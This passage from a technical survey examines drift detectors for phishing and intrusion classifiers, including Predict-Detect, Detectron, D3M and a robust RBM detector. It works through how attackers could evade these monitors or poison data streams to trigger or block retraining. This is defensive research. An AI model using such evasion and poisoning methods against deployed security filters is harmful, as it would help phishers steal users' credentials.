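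Suppose that $N$ is 500, $\theta$ is 3, and the models normally disagree on 4% of pages, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The alarm level is then 7%. If an attack suddenly raises disagreement to 50%, the expected value of the average after $k$ pages is

$$0.5 - 0.46 \times 0.998^k$$

which passes 0.07 after 34 pages. If disagreement rises only to 10%, the alarm takes about 350 pages. A rise to 7% or less never triggers it, except by chance.

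The rule also reacts to falls in the average, so in principle it could catch an attack that fools both models. But the average would have to drop below 1%. If the models agreed on every attack page, that would happen only if attack pages made up more than three quarters of the stream.

There is a problem with $\sigma_{ref}$ that could trip up an operator with a lot of data. It measures how much disagreement varies between tenths of the training set, so it depends on how large the training set is, while the scatter of the moving average depends on $N$. For independent pages with a normal disagreement rate $p$, that scatter is

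$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{2N-1}}$$

or about 0.6 percentage points in this example. If chance is the only reason the tenths differ, a training set of 500 samples gives a $\sigma_{ref}$ of 2.8 points and a sluggish alarm. With a million samples, $\sigma_{ref}$ shrinks to 0.02 / √1,000, or about 0.06 points, and ordinary fluctuations would set off the alarm almost constantly. The simple remedy is to estimate the scatter from the moving average itself during a quiet period.

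### Confirmation

An alarm starts drift confirmation, which uses the next 500 pages in this example. The operator retrains both models only if the prediction model's accuracy on those pages has fallen by more than $\theta$ standard deviations of its accuracy in the ten training tests.

Confirmation takes time, though. If half the pages in the stream are attack pages, about 267 of them arrive during the 34 pages before the alarm and the 500 pages after it, and the prediction model lets most of them through. More will follow while the analysts work. (The simulation supplied the labels at once.)

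The operator has a second, hidden detection model that would recognise many of these pages. If the operator blocked every page it flags, phishers could learn about its features from which pages were blocked, and the model would no longer be hidden. As a compromise, the operator could send the flagged pages to analysts, or add them to a blocklist some time later, so that a phisher can't easily connect the block with a particular test. Phishers would still steal some victims' passwords during the delay.

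### Results against a single attack

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the design on the single simulated attack described earlier, which began halfway through a balanced stream of 20,000 samples. They compared it with a static model, with MD3, and with a monitor that received the true label of every sample. The figures are accuracies over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset (samples, features) | Static model | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Fully labelled monitor |
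|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (500, 10) | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements, human or bot (1,886, 26) | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages (11,055, 46) | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits, 0 or 8 (1,499, 16) | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Share of the stream labelled | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 100% |

The Predict-Detect figures are for the version that splits the features again when it retrains. It used 2.5% of the labels, or one batch of 500, so it raised only one alarm, and that alarm was correct. Its accuracy was between 1.2 and 2.7 points lower than the fully labelled monitor's. Waiting for the alarm and the labels can explain only about 1.2 points of that gap, assuming accuracy was 45 points lower than usual for 534 of the 20,000 samples. The prediction model's smaller set of features probably explains some of the rest.

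MD3 found no drift on any dataset, so it never retrained and did no better than the static model. Its ensemble had 50 members, each with a random half of the features, but the answers visible to the simulated attacker depended on all the members, so the attacker could learn to fool most of them together. The attack samples that remained after the attacker's filtering changed many features at once, so the members agreed on the wrong label.

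This comparison shows convincingly that an attacker can get around MD3, but it is less fair as a contest between the two monitors. The simulated attacker knew to avoid uncertainty, the signal MD3 relies on, but never tried to fool Predict-Detect's detection model.

### How many features to hide

A detection model needs some good features, and every feature it gets is one that the prediction model loses. Sethi and Kantardzic repeated the test with 10%, 25% and 50% of the important features hidden:

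| Dataset | Accuracy with 10% hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | Alarms with 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96% | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Mouse movements | 98% | 97% | 97% | 1 |
| Phishing pages | 93% | 92% | 91% | 2 |
| Digits | 96% | 95% | 94% | 3 |

With 25% or 50% of the features hidden, there was one alarm on every dataset. Hiding only 10% gave slightly higher accuracy but one false alarm on the phishing pages and two on the digits. The false alarms aren't surprising, since 10% of the 16 digit features is only one or two, and a model that uses so few features will often disagree with a better one.

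The accuracy differences are too small to guide a choice. The 50% column should match the main results, but it is about a point higher on two of the datasets, so repeating the same experiment can change the result as much as changing the share of hidden features. The researchers recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the features. On the phishing pages, a single false alarm uses another 500 labels, which an operator might accept for two points of accuracy. If missed attacks were the bigger worry, a stronger detection model would be the better choice.

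### How far the results carry over

The researchers who designed Predict-Detect produced all of these results, using attacks they simulated themselves. The streams were also easier than real traffic, because the simulator draws legitimate samples from the same dataset that it uses to train the models. A stream of 20,000 needs 10,000 legitimate samples, but the synthetic dataset has only 500 samples across both classes, so each legitimate one must have appeared at least 20 times on average. A real filter constantly receives new legitimate pages, and its two models may disagree on them, so it would probably raise more false alarms than the few in these tests.

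The synthetic data are also an ideal case for splitting features. In each of the ten features, legitimate samples average 0.75 and malicious ones 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold halfway between the two averages is five standard deviations from each, so a detection model given any one feature could separate the classes almost perfectly.

Real features are less generous. Sethi and Kantardzic checked five security datasets by training a linear SVM on all the features and then separate ones on each half:

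| Dataset | All features | Weaker half | Weakest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Phishing pages | 96.3% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Spam | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| SpamAssassin | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Network intrusions | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.1% |

For spam, with 499 features, hiding half of them barely reduces accuracy. For phishing pages, it lowers accuracy by about four points, whether or not there is an attack. On a balanced stream, an attack that gets every phishing page past the filter lowers accuracy by about 48 points while it lasts. Hiding half the features is therefore worthwhile for phishing only if such attacks would otherwise be under way and unnoticed roughly 9% of the time or more. An operator who expects a few short attacks a year would do better to keep all the features in the visible model and pay for regular labels. Hiding fewer features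 reduces the accuracy loss but risks more false alarms.

High accuracy in both halves also doesn't guarantee that an attack on one will leave the other unaffected. That requires the hidden features to stay the same when an attacker changes the visible ones, which the accuracy test can't check because it uses no attacks.

Rare attacks are also hard to detect. With the earlier illustrative values, suppose malicious pages make up 5% of the stream and all switch to a form on which the two models disagree. Disagreement rises from 4% to 8.8%, and the alarm goes off after about 490 pages. Sethi and Kantardzic lowered $\theta$ to 1.5 for their tests on unbalanced streams, which would cut this to about 190. If malicious pages make up 1% of the stream, disagreement rises by only one point and stays below even the lower threshold. A larger $N$ would reduce the noise and allow a tighter threshold, but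 the average would respond more slowly.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors which seem effective can fail once an attacker takes their score into account. In object detection for self-driving cars, however, *AdROD* (2026) found that diverse models still made attacks harder when the attacker allowed for the disagreement rule. Outsiders can't read a hidden model's score, but secrecy is a weaker protection than a feature that is hard to fake. A phisher can copy a bank's page layout in seconds, whether or not the layout seems to matter, but a domain with ten years of honest history is harder to get. An operator who splits the features by hand could therefore give the detection model some that attackers would struggle to imitate even if they knew about them.

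## Models trained to disagree on new data

An attack that fools every ensemble member doesn't change how often they disagree. The operator can still get a warning by training a new model, often called a critic, to label past pages as before but contradict the deployed filter on as many pages as possible in the latest batch. If the critic succeeds, the past data are consistent with either label for those pages, and the filter is only extrapolating.

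In the toy example, if the filter checks only the domain, phishers send pages with an old domain but few internal links (1, 0). A critic that checks only the links labels every past page correctly and disagrees with the filter on every attack page. If the phishers copy legitimate pages in both respects (1, 1), the critic can't disagree with the filter on the attack pages without also mislabelling past legitimate pages.

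### A test for harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test on this idea and named it the Detectron. It assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed, so it looks only for virtual drift. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the labelled past data, $\mathbf{Q}$ the new batch, $f$ the filter and $g$ the critic. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf{P} \cup \mathbf{Q}|}\left(\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathbf{P}} \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x \in \mathbf{Q}} \tilde{\ell}(g(x), f(x))\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{Q}|+1}$$

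where $\ell$ is the usual training loss and $\tilde{\ell}$ is low when the critic contradicts the filter. With two classes, this just means training on the filter's labels after flipping them.

The small $\lambda$ gives past data priority. For a batch of 50 pages, $\lambda$ is 1/51, so contradicting the filter on all 50 pages carries slightly less weight than classifying one past page correctly. A single past legitimate page with the same features as every page in the batch is therefore enough to prevent the contradiction.

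The Detectron trains up to five critics in turn, each on the pages that earlier critics failed to contradict. It then measures the share of the batch that at least one critic contradicts. A flexible model can memorise a small batch and contradict the filter anywhere, so this share alone is weak evidence of drift. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on 100 batches of held-out past data and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of them. They also stop training a critic early if its performance on past data drops by more than 5%.

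This calibration can require up to 500 critics, and the operator would have to repeat it after each retraining. But it gives far more warning than waiting for an existing ensemble to disagree. The table shows how often each method detected a real change, with false alarms set to 5%:

| New data | Existing ensemble, 10 samples | Existing ensemble, 50 samples | Detectron, 10 samples | Detectron, 50 samples |
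|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 23% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 10% | 13% | 97% | 96% |
| Heart patients from other countries | 2% | 32% | 24% | 82% |

The tissue images provide the most convincing evidence. On the heart data, the Detectron used gradient-boosted trees and the ensemble used small neural networks, so part of the difference in their results may come from the models. On the photographs, the critics tended to contradict the model's wrong predictions before its correct ones, which suggests that an operator could start by sending the oracle the samples that the critics contradict earliest.

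All three changes made the models less accurate, and the calibration used unchanged data, so the experiments don't show whether the Detectron ignores harmless changes. Its definition of "harmful" is also broad, since a shift counts if several models that work well on past data would disagree more on the new data, even if the deployed model is still right. And if the model family is too simple to represent the true boundary, the critics may be unable to contradict the filter, even where it is wrong.

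### From a warning to a bound on the error

A critic can also give the operator an estimate of how bad things might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the difference between two models' disagreement on new data $T$ and on past data $S$:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')$$

If $h'$ is the true labelling $y^*$, disagreement with it is simply error. The filter's error on new data is therefore exactly

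$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$$

The operator doesn't know $y^*$ on the new pages, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a critic trained to make $\Delta$ as large as possible. They assume that the true labelling doesn't produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \hat{\epsilon}_S(h) + \hat{\Delta}(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

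where the hats mark measured values and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of past and new samples.

Suppose a filter is wrong on 2% of past pages, and the critic contradicts it on 1% of past pages and 31% of new ones. With 5,000 pages of each kind and $\delta$ = 1%, the last term is 4.8 percentage points, so the filter's error is at most 36.8%. With 500 of each, that term is 15.2 points, and the bound rises to 47.2%.

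Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so the case for it has to come from experiments. On 11 image benchmarks, a bound based on the networks' internal features always held, but it was 28 points away from the true error on average. A version based on the networks' outputs was 15 points away and held 98.9% of the time. Four existing estimators came within 7 to 11 points but underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases.

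Those figures exclude networks trained to make old and new data look alike. On such networks, the output-based bound held only 75% of the time, because critics have fewer differences to use in telling the two apart. Phishers could cause the same problem by imitating legitimate pages.

### Does the bound survive an attacker?

Rosenfeld and Garg justify their assumption by saying that neither the new distribution nor the true labels are "chosen adversarially" with respect to the classifier. They add in a footnote that accuracy would be exactly 0% if the true labels were always the worst possible, and ask "when does that ever happen?" Accuracy on attack pages routinely falls that low. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, nearly every attack sample got past the classifier.

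The bound can still hold when this premise is false. If phishers send (1, 0), the critic that checks links contradicts the filter on all of those pages, so the bound covers the lost accuracy. It can even hold for perfect imitations. Suppose half the stream is phishing and all the phishing pages move to (1, 1). That combination grows from 50% of the stream to 100%, and a critic that labels it phishing contradicts the filter on half of the past pages and all of the new ones. The discrepancy is 50 points, which equals the rise in the error rate. The Detectron would miss this attack because it gives past labels priority.

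Suppose instead that 99% of pages are legitimate, and phishers add imitations until they make up 10% of the stream. The share of pages at (1, 1) rises only from 99% to 99.1%. No critic can produce a discrepancy above 0.1 percentage points, even though the error rate rises by 10 points.

A more recent version of the bound would also fail in the balanced stream. Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed in *ODD* that where past and new data overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the filter, which can make the bound needlessly loose. Their method discounts disagreement in the overlap, and it gave tighter bounds on their benchmarks. It assumes that the filter's error in the overlap is no higher on new data than on past data, which is sensible for ordinary drift but false if all the phishers move to (1, 1). The discrepancy as *ODD* defines it would then be zero, even though the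 filter would miss every phishing page.

### Monitoring without the past data

The Detectron has to keep its training data and train new critics for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both with D3M, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They build the filter as a neural network whose last layer outputs a range of plausible scores for each input. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range, measures how often each set differs from the filter's usual labels, and keeps the highest rate. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with batches of held-out past data. D3M takes much less computation than the Detectron, but it doesn't work for a filter made of decision trees.

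With 50 samples, D3M detected 74% of the changes in the photographs, 99% in the tissue images and 69% in the heart data. The heart result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. The paper reports 83%, 96% and 82% for the Detectron, but Ginsberg and colleagues published the same figures for a false-alarm rate of 5%. D3M was set to 10%, so the comparison probably favours D3M.

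Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless change. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, performance dropped and D3M detected the change.

Their argument that disagreement implies lost accuracy has a gap, though. It assumes that the true labelling stays the same and that the old and new distributions differ by at most $\kappa$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any set of inputs. The lemma then requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the filter's error on past data. But the inputs on which two models disagree are a set, so disagreement can rise by at most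 $\kappa$, and the condition can't be met if the data have changed at all.

If accuracy has fallen and the true labelling is among the models considered, at least one model that works on past data disagrees with the filter more on new data than on past data. D3M can still miss this rise in disagreement if other models already disagree with a poorly trained filter just as much on past data. An alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, so the operator still needs to confirm the drift.

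### Flipped labels in a data stream

*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* adapts the idea to ensembles that learn continuously. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Split the batch into an earlier part, Q, and a later part, R.
2. Let the ensemble label both parts, then flip those pseudo-labels.
3. Make two copies of the ensemble. Train one on the flipped Q and the other on the flipped R.
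4. Within each copy, calculate the disagreement rate of every pair of members.
5. Compare the two sets of rates with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and signal drift if they differ significantly.

The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

$$\max_d |F_Q(d) - F_R(d)|$$

where $F_Q(d)$ is the share of pairs in the first copy whose disagreement rate is at most $d$, and $F_R(d)$ is the same for the second.

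This differs from the Detectron in two ways that could weaken the signal. First, the critics are meant to stay consistent with past data, but the published algorithm trains them only on the flipped batch, so they retain what they learned from past data only because they start as copies. Second, the method compares the members with each other, not with the original ensemble. If a share $q$ of the members adopts the flipped label for a page, about $2q(1-q)$ of the pairs disagree on it. That is 18% whether a tenth or nine tenths of the members switch, so a flipped label that few members learned can look the same as one that nearly all of them learned.

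The significance test is also too lenient. An ensemble of 100 members has 4,950 pairs, and the test treats the pairs' rates as independent even though each member appears in 99 pairs. With 4,950 independent values, a gap of 0.027 would count as significant at the 5% level.

The researchers tried the method on synthetic streams of 90,000 samples with five drifts each. They used ensembles of 100 learners, either neural networks or incremental decision trees, which grow as data arrive. They compared it with 11 other detectors, six based on errors and five on the data. These are the results for abrupt drift, including two of the rivals. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures for ten streams:

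| Method | Needs labels | Mean delay on SEA0 (false alarms) | Mean delay, ten streams | False alarms, ten streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained disagreement, neural networks | No | 365 (1) | 907 | 14 |
| Trained disagreement, trees | No | 2,025 (0) | 1,962 | 85 |
| BNDM, monitors the data | No | 173 (0) | 489 | 202 |
| HDDM-A, monitors errors | Yes | 71 (0) | 301 | 25 |

The method was slow with neural networks but raised few false alarms, which may suit an operator who pays for 500 labels after each alarm. It was clearly worse with trees.

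The published table omits the share of drifts detected, one of the researchers' measures, so a detector with a good average delay could still have missed drifts. They also tuned the detectors with a score that requires knowing where the drifts are, which an operator wouldn't.

SEA0 is an odd test for a monitor that doesn't use labels. The paper describes drift in the SEA streams as a rotating class boundary. If nothing else changes, the drift doesn't affect the inputs. Trained disagreement could then react only because the ensemble had been learning from true labels, and BNDM's quick detection would be hard to explain.

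### Are the trees too rigid?

The researchers blame the trees' rigidity. While a neural network can adjust all its weights after each sample, an incremental tree learns mainly by adding splits. It adds them only when it has enough evidence and rarely removes them. A short batch of flipped labels may therefore hardly change the tree's predictions, even if past data barely constrain them.

This explanation, which the researchers call a hypothesis, is plausible, and the Detectron's success with gradient-boosted trees fits it. Those critics learned from past and new data together, so they didn't have to undo splits made earlier in a stream. But the experiment doesn't isolate rigidity as the cause, because networks and incremental trees also differ in how they represent a boundary, how fast they learn and how they respond to repeated samples.

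An experiment could test this explanation by changing only how easily the trees adapt, for instance by letting them split on less evidence or showing them the flipped batch several times, and recording how many flipped labels each copy learns. If more flexible trees learned more of these labels and detected drift sooner, that would support the explanation. If they learned the labels but still missed the drift, the problem would be in the comparison of pairs.

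### Where an attacker could break the test

The 2026 method borrows Rosenfeld and Garg's premise that neither the true labelling nor the new distribution is adversarial, and its streams contain no attacks. The comparison of Q with R is probably its easiest step to defeat. If attack pages make up the same share of both halves, the two copies learn from similar data and the test has no difference to detect. An attacker can come close to this without knowing where the batches begin. If a campaign grows steadily from 0 to 30% of the stream over 100 batches, the attack share differs between the two halves of a batch by only 0.15 percentage points. The Detectron avoids this weakness because it compares each batch with a fixed set of past data.

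Attackers can defeat the Detectron at the training step by sending pages that have the same features as past legitimate pages. This attack, called data nullification, takes more work than fooling the filter.

The kind of attack that MD3 missed in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, in which all the members confidently gave the same wrong label, falls between these extremes. If no past data lie where the attack pages land, a critic should be able to contradict the filter there. Trained disagreement may therefore reveal attacks that ordinary disagreement can't, but none of these papers tests this.

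Researchers could use a simulator such as AP-Stream to attack one deployed ensemble, then run MD3, the Detectron and the Q–R method on the same recording up to each one's first alarm. None of the monitors changes the model before its first alarm, so all of them would face the same attack. The attacks should include sudden and gradual ones, with some pages landing in empty regions and others among legitimate pages. The control would be ordinary drift that reduces the filter's accuracy just as much but doesn't depend on probing it. If the monitors caught the ordinary drift and missed the attacks, that would show how much the assumption of non-adversarial drift matters.

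In a second round, the attacker would know about the monitor, train a critic on similar data and discard any page that the critic easily contradicts. The remaining pages would probably look more like legitimate ones and be harder to produce. The researchers should count how many attack pages still get through, because a monitor that makes attacks harder can be useful even if it never raises an alarm.

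## False drift: poisoned data meant to provoke or block retraining

Most attackers trying to get phishing pages past a filter have good reason to avoid triggering its drift monitor. But some may want to trigger it, because an alarm can determine when the filter changes and which data it learns from.

A fast automatic response makes this easier. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* describes a phishing-detection pipeline whose monitor raised an alarm 18 seconds after a stream of disguised web addresses began. Retraining the model on recent data, including the disguised addresses, and deploying it took another 27 seconds. That is impressive if the attack is real, but no analyst could check a batch of pages in that time. The pipeline's drift measure is the population stability index,

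$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the old and new shares of samples in bin $i$. The alarm sounds above 0.2. If a bin that used to hold 1% of the traffic grows to 10%, the index reaches 0.216. So an attacker who can supply about a tenth of the traffic can choose when the model retrains.

*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* describes an attack that provokes a device into training on poisoned data. The device first learns what normal readings from a motion sensor look like. Without changing the software or any labels, the attacker then uses a loudspeaker to disturb the sensor until the device signals drift and trains a second model on the disturbed readings. After the attacker switches the loudspeaker off, the device still recognises normal readings because it has kept its original model. But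 readings like the disturbed ones would now match the second model and pass as normal too.

Drift confirmation would stop a phishing filter from making an update like this one, provided that the labels are correct and the filter is still accurate. But confirmation uses up labels. An operator who can get 1,000 labels a week and spends 500 on each alarm has none left after two false alarms, so a real attack later that week would go unconfirmed. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that wasting labels this way works even if the expert recognises every planted sample, because the time and money have already been spent.

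### Scattered samples and false concepts

Attackers can also try to block an update that the filter needs. In work that appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2023, Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning attacks on data streams into two types:

| | Instance-based poisoning | Concept-based poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted data | Separate samples with wrong labels or altered features | Many similar samples that form a consistent false pattern |
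| Effect on alarms | No false alarms, but real drift looks smaller than it is | False alarms, or no alarm when real drift occurs |
| Effect on adaptation | Slower, or the model fits noise | The model learns a false concept or keeps an outdated one |

Suppose phishers have moved to a new page template. Scattered poisoned samples that follow the old pattern can make it look as if little has changed, so the filter adapts more slowly. Outlier detection may catch these samples if they are rare. A false concept is harder to remove because its samples lie close together and share a label, like those of a real concept. The attacker also needs to know more about the real data to create one.

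The claim that scattered samples don't cause false alarms is doubtful. If a filter is normally wrong on 5% of pages and an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random, the measured error rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%. If the attack starts after 1,000 pages, DDM would signal drift about 180 labelled pages later, although neither the pages nor the filter has changed.

Hiding a real drift from an error monitor takes far more data than provoking an update, so an attacker with limited resources will find it much harder. Suppose an attack raises the filter's error rate from 5% to 20%, and the attacker floods the stream with old-style pages on which the error rate is still 5%. If these make up half the labelled pages, the measured rate is 12.5%, still well above normal. To keep it at 6%, they would have to make up 93%. Confusing the update takes less data than hiding the drift, because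 planted samples only have to outnumber genuine ones in the part of the feature space that the filter needs to relearn.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training data of five intrusion detectors and counted the alarms raised by EDDM, a drift detector. With Leveraging Bagging, EDDM raised no alarms when the labels were correct, 15 when 40% were flipped and 10 when all were flipped. With a Hoeffding tree, it raised 13, 13 and 10. The number of alarms therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much of the data is poisoned.

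They also checked whether the alarms coincided with poisoned samples, and found no overlap for flipped labels. But when every label is wrong, any alarm on the training data must coincide with a poisoned sample. The alarms and the poison were probably in different sets of records. If so, the lack of overlap is no evidence against the poison having caused the alarms.

Their defence, adversarial training, adds a corrupted copy of each training batch. With this defence, Streaming Random Patches was 11.2% accurate when all the original labels were correct and 90.6% accurate when all of them were wrong. If the data have two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it right, so the defence may have undone the attack. But it is hardly usable in practice, because it leaves the model mostly wrong when there is no attack.

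### A drift detector that discounts outliers

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to react to real drift but not to poisoned data. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a small neural network that learns which values tend to occur together. The network has a visible layer $v$ with one neuron per feature, a hidden layer $h$ that summarises the features, and a class layer $z$ with one neuron per label. The hidden layer is connected to the other two. The machine is called "restricted" because neurons within the same layer are not connected to each other.

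Every combination of neuron states has an energy,

$$E(v,h,z) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_k c_k z_k - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} v_i h_j - \sum_{j,k} u_{jk} h_j z_k$$

and a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$, so combinations with low energy are likely. The weights $w$ and $u$ set the strength of the connections, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how readily each neuron switches on. If most legitimate pages have an old domain and mostly internal links, training lowers the energy of that combination.

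The basic detector then works in five steps:

1. Train the network on a batch of 25 to 100 labelled samples. Each weight changes according to
$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\right)$$
where $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The two terms in brackets measure how often neurons $i$ and $j$ are active together, first in the data and then in the network's own reconstructions. The weight stops changing when they match.
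2. Pass each new sample and its label to the hidden layer, then reconstruct both from the hidden layer alone.
3. Calculate the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original and the reconstruction, and average it over the batch.
4. Fit a straight line to the recent batch averages. Its slope is the trend.
5. Test whether the trend up to one batch helps to predict the trend up to the next. If it doesn't, signal drift.

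For a sample with features $x$ and label $y$, the error in step 3 is

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2}$$

where the tildes mark reconstructed values and $y_k$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for any other. Suppose a phishing page has an old domain but few internal links (1, 0). A network trained on older pages might reconstruct it as (0.9, 0.8) and give "phishing" a probability of 60%. The error is then about 0.98, mostly because the network expected internal links. Since the label is part of the calculation, the detector needs labelled samples.

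Step 5 uses a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series improves forecasts of another. The standard version assumes by default that it doesn't, so failing to find a connection could mean either that the stream has changed or that the window holds too few batches to detect one.

The robust version adds two safeguards. One is a robust gradient, which multiplies the data term in step 1 by a truncation factor $\hat\theta_i$:

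$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\left(\hat\theta_i\,\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\right)$$

The factor comes from a robust estimate of a typical value, meaning one that extreme values barely affect. The average of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 is 20.8, but a robust estimate stays close to 1. A few extreme samples therefore can't change the weights much.

The published formula, however, applies the estimate to each sample's loss, which is commonly 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. With this loss, there are no extreme values to discount, and a batch without errors would get a factor of 0, so the network would learn nothing from it. The code presumably works differently.

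The other safeguard is a modified energy function with two extra terms,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i g_i (v_i - \tilde{v}_i)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\tilde{v}_i - \tilde{b}_i)^2}{\tilde\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\tilde{v}_i$ is a noisy counterpart of feature $i$ and $g_i$ is a gate that is either 1 or 0. With the gate at 1, any gap between $v_i$ and $\tilde{v}_i$ raises the energy. With the gate at 0, the gap costs nothing, and the network attributes $\tilde{v}_i$ to a separate noise distribution with mean $\tilde{b}_i$ and variance $\tilde\sigma_i^2$. Because that distribution has its own centre, it can in principle absorb a whole cluster of false samples.

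### Relative Loss of Robustness

To compare detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk introduced a measure they call Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). If a classifier scores $M_0$ on clean data and $M_l$ at poisoning level $l$, then

$$RLR_l = \frac{M_0 - M_l}{M_0}$$

For example, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives 0.2, or a loss of one fifth. The overall measure combines several levels:

$$RLR = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\omega_l\,RLR_l, \qquad \sum_l \omega_l = 1$$

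The weights already turn the sum into an average, so dividing by the number of levels $L$ averages twice. With five levels, the result can't exceed 0.2.

The published results don't follow this definition. They range from 0.07 to 0.95, and the tables rank the highest value as best, even though a higher loss should be worse. They may show the share of accuracy that the classifier kept, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Readers can therefore use the results to rank the detectors, but not to tell how much accuracy each one saved.

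The experiments used 12 data streams, each with 1 million to 9.6 million samples. Six were artificial, and six came from real sources such as network intrusions and attacks by hijacked household devices. To simulate instance-based poisoning, the researchers flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the samples at random. To simulate concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each.

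The five rivals were all error monitors: EDDM, RDDM, the moving-average monitor of Ross and colleagues, and two that compare recent results with earlier ones, FHDDM and WSTD. Every detector worked with the same kind of classifier, an adaptive Hoeffding tree. The table gives averages over the 12 streams, calculated from the preprint's figures, with higher values ranked as better:

| Poisoning | Samples labelled | EDDM | WSTD (best rival) | Robust RBM |
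|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Instance-based | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Concept-based | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The robust RBM ranked first on every stream in all four settings, and its lead was largest against false concepts. Averaged over full and sparse labels, the RBM without its two safeguards scored 0.58 against scattered samples and 0.35 against false concepts. Adding only the robust gradient raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.48, while adding only the modified energy function raised them to about 0.65 and 0.60. With both safeguards, the scores were 0.76 and 0.70. This fits the idea that the gradient mainly protects against scattered samples and the energy function mainly against false concepts.

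The damage to the rivals is harder to explain. Even 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 samples, or 2.5% of the smallest stream. Yet Korycki and Krawczyk report that with every rival, the classifier eventually did worse than random guessing. If the false concepts were evenly spaced, the classifier had nearly 10,000 clean samples after each one, which should have been enough for at least a partial recovery.

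The safeguards also protect only the detector. The classifier still learns from the poisoned samples, so an operator using this design would need a separate way to keep them out of the training data.

### Large campaigns and patient ones

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poisoned data from real drift by assuming that real drift becomes more prominent as the stream continues, while poisoned data appears intermittently and makes up a small share of the stream. They consider equal amounts of valid and adversarial data highly unlikely.

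That may be true of the whole stream but false of the data used for retraining. Suppose poison makes up 2% of the stream, and the operator labels only the 5% of pages that look most unusual. If all the poison is among them, it makes up 40% of the new training data. Poison can also make up a large share of one class. If one page in a hundred is phishing, an attacker who submits as many malicious pages as all other phishers combined supplies half the malicious class with only about 1% of the traffic. Once poison exceeds half the data, a robust method can help the attacker by treating the genuine samples as outliers.

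Patience helps an attacker less than it might seem, at least where legitimate data are plentiful. Take a feature whose legitimate values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A model moves its centre to the mean of each new batch, but first discards any value more than three standard deviations from the current centre. The attacker supplies a share $a$ of each batch and always places those samples a distance $d$ beyond the current centre $m$, close enough to avoid the cut. The centre stops moving when

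$$m = a(m+d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{a\,d}{1-a}$$

With $d = 2$ and 10% of the samples, the centre never gets further than 0.22, however long the attacker keeps going. With half the samples it reaches 2, and with 60% it reaches 3. (This ignores legitimate samples that the model starts to discard as its centre moves, which would help the attacker.)

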